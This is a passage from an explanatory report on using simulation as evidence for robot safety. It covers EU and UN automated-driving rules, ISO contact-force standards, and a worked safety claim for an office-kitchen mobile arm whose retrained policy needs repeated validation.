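5. the remaining uncertainty, with safety margins where it calls for them

For the mobile arm, a sensitivity analysis would show that an extra 0.1 s of delay adds 10 cm to the stopping distance at 1 m/s, while the cup's friction does not affect it. The engineers would then know to measure the delay carefully before making claims about stopping.

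The manufacturer proposes and justifies a threshold for acceptable agreement, since the regulation doesn't set one. The authority may audit the documents or run its own physical tests.

Simulators that contain randomness must also be able to repeat a run exactly. The simulator used by Peng and colleagues would not have met this requirement.

Another requirement, much harder to meet, is that the validation scenarios must be sufficient for the toolchain to perform the same way in scenarios outside them. In the trials by Peng and colleagues, for example, simulated and real violation rates stopped agreeing once the scenes changed. A manufacturer can make such a failure less likely by validating in varied scenes, but no finite set of scenarios can rule it out.

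The regulation therefore also relies on evidence from vehicles in use. Manufacturers must report serious collisions without delay and show each year that performance on the road is consistent with the pre-approval assessment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the rules on simulation unchanged but added requirements for approving automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. An earlier scheme capped each vehicle type at 1,500 registrations a year.

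The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object. The regulation becomes law at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object, so in early December 2026 it is still a draft, provisionally numbered 185.

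The UN approach relies less on fixed tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in use and a safety case, according to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) outlines a parallel global regulation that requires virtual, track and real-world testing. Countries would still have to write that regulation into their own law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

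Under the UN regulation, assessors also run tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), an explanatory proposal, would allow these tests to be virtual within the scope and capability of the toolchain. This could save a lot of track time, but if the assessor uses the manufacturer's toolchain and it omits part of the braking delay, the confirmatory tests will contain the same error as the originals. At least some confirmatory tests should therefore be physical.

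The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also has a final draft of a standard for assessing virtual test environments for automated driving. The standard doesn't cover validating individual models of sensors or vehicle motion, so manufacturers will still need other evidence for those models.

### Industrial and humanoid robots

The standards closest to an office-kitchen arm were written for factory robots, not road vehicles. Kim and colleagues name ISO 10218 among the industrial standards that govern physical safety. Its 2025 edition includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification that the 140 N and 280 N limits for hands come from.

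The limits apply to pressure as well as force, because the same force does more harm through a narrow edge. A push of 140 N produces a pressure of 35 N/cm² through a flat pad of 4 cm², but 280 N/cm² through an edge of 0.5 cm². Simulators that reduce contact to a few points can't predict pressure, even if they get the total force right.

Engineers usually check the limits by bringing the robot into contact with an instrument that records force and pressure. The instrument has a spring and a soft pad to imitate a body part. ISO/PAS 5672, published in 2023, describes the test methods. The industrial-robot standards don't appear to offer an equivalent of the EU's route for validating a virtual toolchain, so operators can't assume that a simulated force will be accepted in place of a measured one. Simulation can still help engineers choose where to measure, since impact force varies widely within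 a robot's workspace.

A fixed arm usually becomes safer when it stops, but a legged or humanoid robot that loses power may fall on somebody. If a 70 kg robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 550 joules, whereas an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg moving at 1 m/s has 5 joules of kinetic energy. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Until such rules are settled, a developer can't assume that a claim about the force of a humanoid's arm also covers a fall. Falls need their own safety property and physical tests.

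### A claim for the mobile arm, property by property

None of these documents was written for an arm that clears cups in an office kitchen, but its operator can apply the same principles. The table sketches a claim with invented numbers:

| Requirement | Operating range | Simulator features needed | Paired evidence | Remaining error | Physical test still required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay 0.5 m from people | Arm at up to 0.5 m/s, people standing or walking past | Shapes, localisation, delay, braking | 299 runs past dummies | Clearance up to 8 cm too large | Runs in the real kitchen, including glass and poor light |
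| Stop in time | Up to 1 m/s, load up to 2 kg | Delay, braking | 60 emergency stops | Distance up to 4 cm too short | Weekly stop at full speed and load |
| Limit contact force | Empty gripper, up to 0.2 m/s near a place where a hand could be trapped | Effective mass, stiffness, reaction to contact | 60 impacts on a force sensor | Real force up to 1.6 times the simulated one | Force and pressure at the worst positions, for each gripper |
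| Avoid spills | Dry cups, filled to 2 cm below the rim | Friction, grip force, liquid | 50 runs with water | Unknown for wet cups | Hard stops with wet and dry cups |
| Leave hazardous objects alone | 20 listed products, normal kitchen lighting | Labels, lighting, wording of instructions | 40 scenes with empty bottles | 2 bottles recognised only in simulation | New products, hidden labels |

The operating range is as important as the numbers. The first row leaves out people who walk up to the arm, because even a stationary arm can't keep 0.5 m away from them. Spills from wet cups have no error limit, so the claim doesn't cover them.

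The claim should also state what kind of evidence supports each row. Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. The 299 runs past dummies are statistical evidence because they support a limit with a stated confidence. Two misrecognised bottles in 40 hand-picked scenes show that a problem exists, but not how often it occurs in the kitchen.

In 299 pairs of simulated and real runs, the simulator overstated the smallest clearance by at most 8 cm, so the simulated arm has to stay at least 0.58 m from people to support a real clearance of 0.5 m. Suppose it keeps that distance in 10,000 further runs. The real arm could then come too close only if a simulated run came closer than 0.58 m, which has a probability of at most about 0.03%, or if the simulator's error exceeded 8 cm, which has a probability of at most 1%. The real violation rate is therefore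 at most about 1%, if the arm's work resembles the paired runs.

But if the physical arm kept its distance in all 299 paired runs, those runs alone would support a limit of 1%, so the simulator has hardly lowered the limit for this version of the policy. The simulator becomes more useful when the policy changes, because the operator can reuse much of what they learned about its error from the paired runs.

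For a hand trapped against a table, the two-mass collision model predicts a force of 173 N at 0.2 m/s. Multiplying this by the remaining error factor of 1.6 gives 277 N, just under the 280 N limit for brief contact. The arm must also reduce its force to below 140 N within half a second, which depends on control software that the simulator may not reproduce.

A clearance claim can cover a fairly wide range of loads and tools, while a force claim needs new measurements for almost every change to the arm. If the arm picks up a 2 kg pot and brakes with the same force, its braking distance from 0.5 m/s grows by about 6 mm, which a slightly larger margin can absorb. But the force on a trapped hand rises to 190 N in the model and up to 304 N with the error factor, which is over the limit. A new gripper with a sharper edge could exceed the pressure limit even if the force stayed the same.

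### When the policy changes every week

A team that retrains its policy every week could object that nobody has time for this. The table lists 509 physical tests, which would take more than 14 hours even at the speed of AutoEval's automated station, and people would have to set up the dummies, cups of water and bottles. The policy might be out of date by the time the team finished the documents describing it.

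Much of the evidence doesn't depend on the policy, though. The 60 emergency stops and 60 impacts test the machine, so their results stay valid after retraining if the hardware, control software and speed limits stay the same. Keeping the speed limits outside the neural network prevents retraining from changing them. The EU regulation lets manufacturers reuse results from earlier credibility assessments. It also sorts simulation tools by how serious their errors could be, so some don't need a full assessment.

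The clearance runs depend partly on the policy, because a new version may move in ways the old one didn't. The team could check that the new version's speeds and distances stay within the tested range and run 30 new pairs. If errors above 8 cm now occurred in 10% of runs, the new pairs would have a 96% chance of including at least one such error. At 3%, the chance would be only 60%, so the team would still need a full set of pairs from time to time. ASME's VVUQ 50.1, a guide to the life cycle of computational models, also treats verification and validation as work that continues while a model is in use.

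These savings don't extend to recognition, because retraining can change which bottles the arm recognises even if the robot and the simulator stay the same. Last week's test on 40 scenes is therefore weak evidence about this week's policy. The team can still retrain every week, but it should repeat that test before installing a new version in the kitchen.
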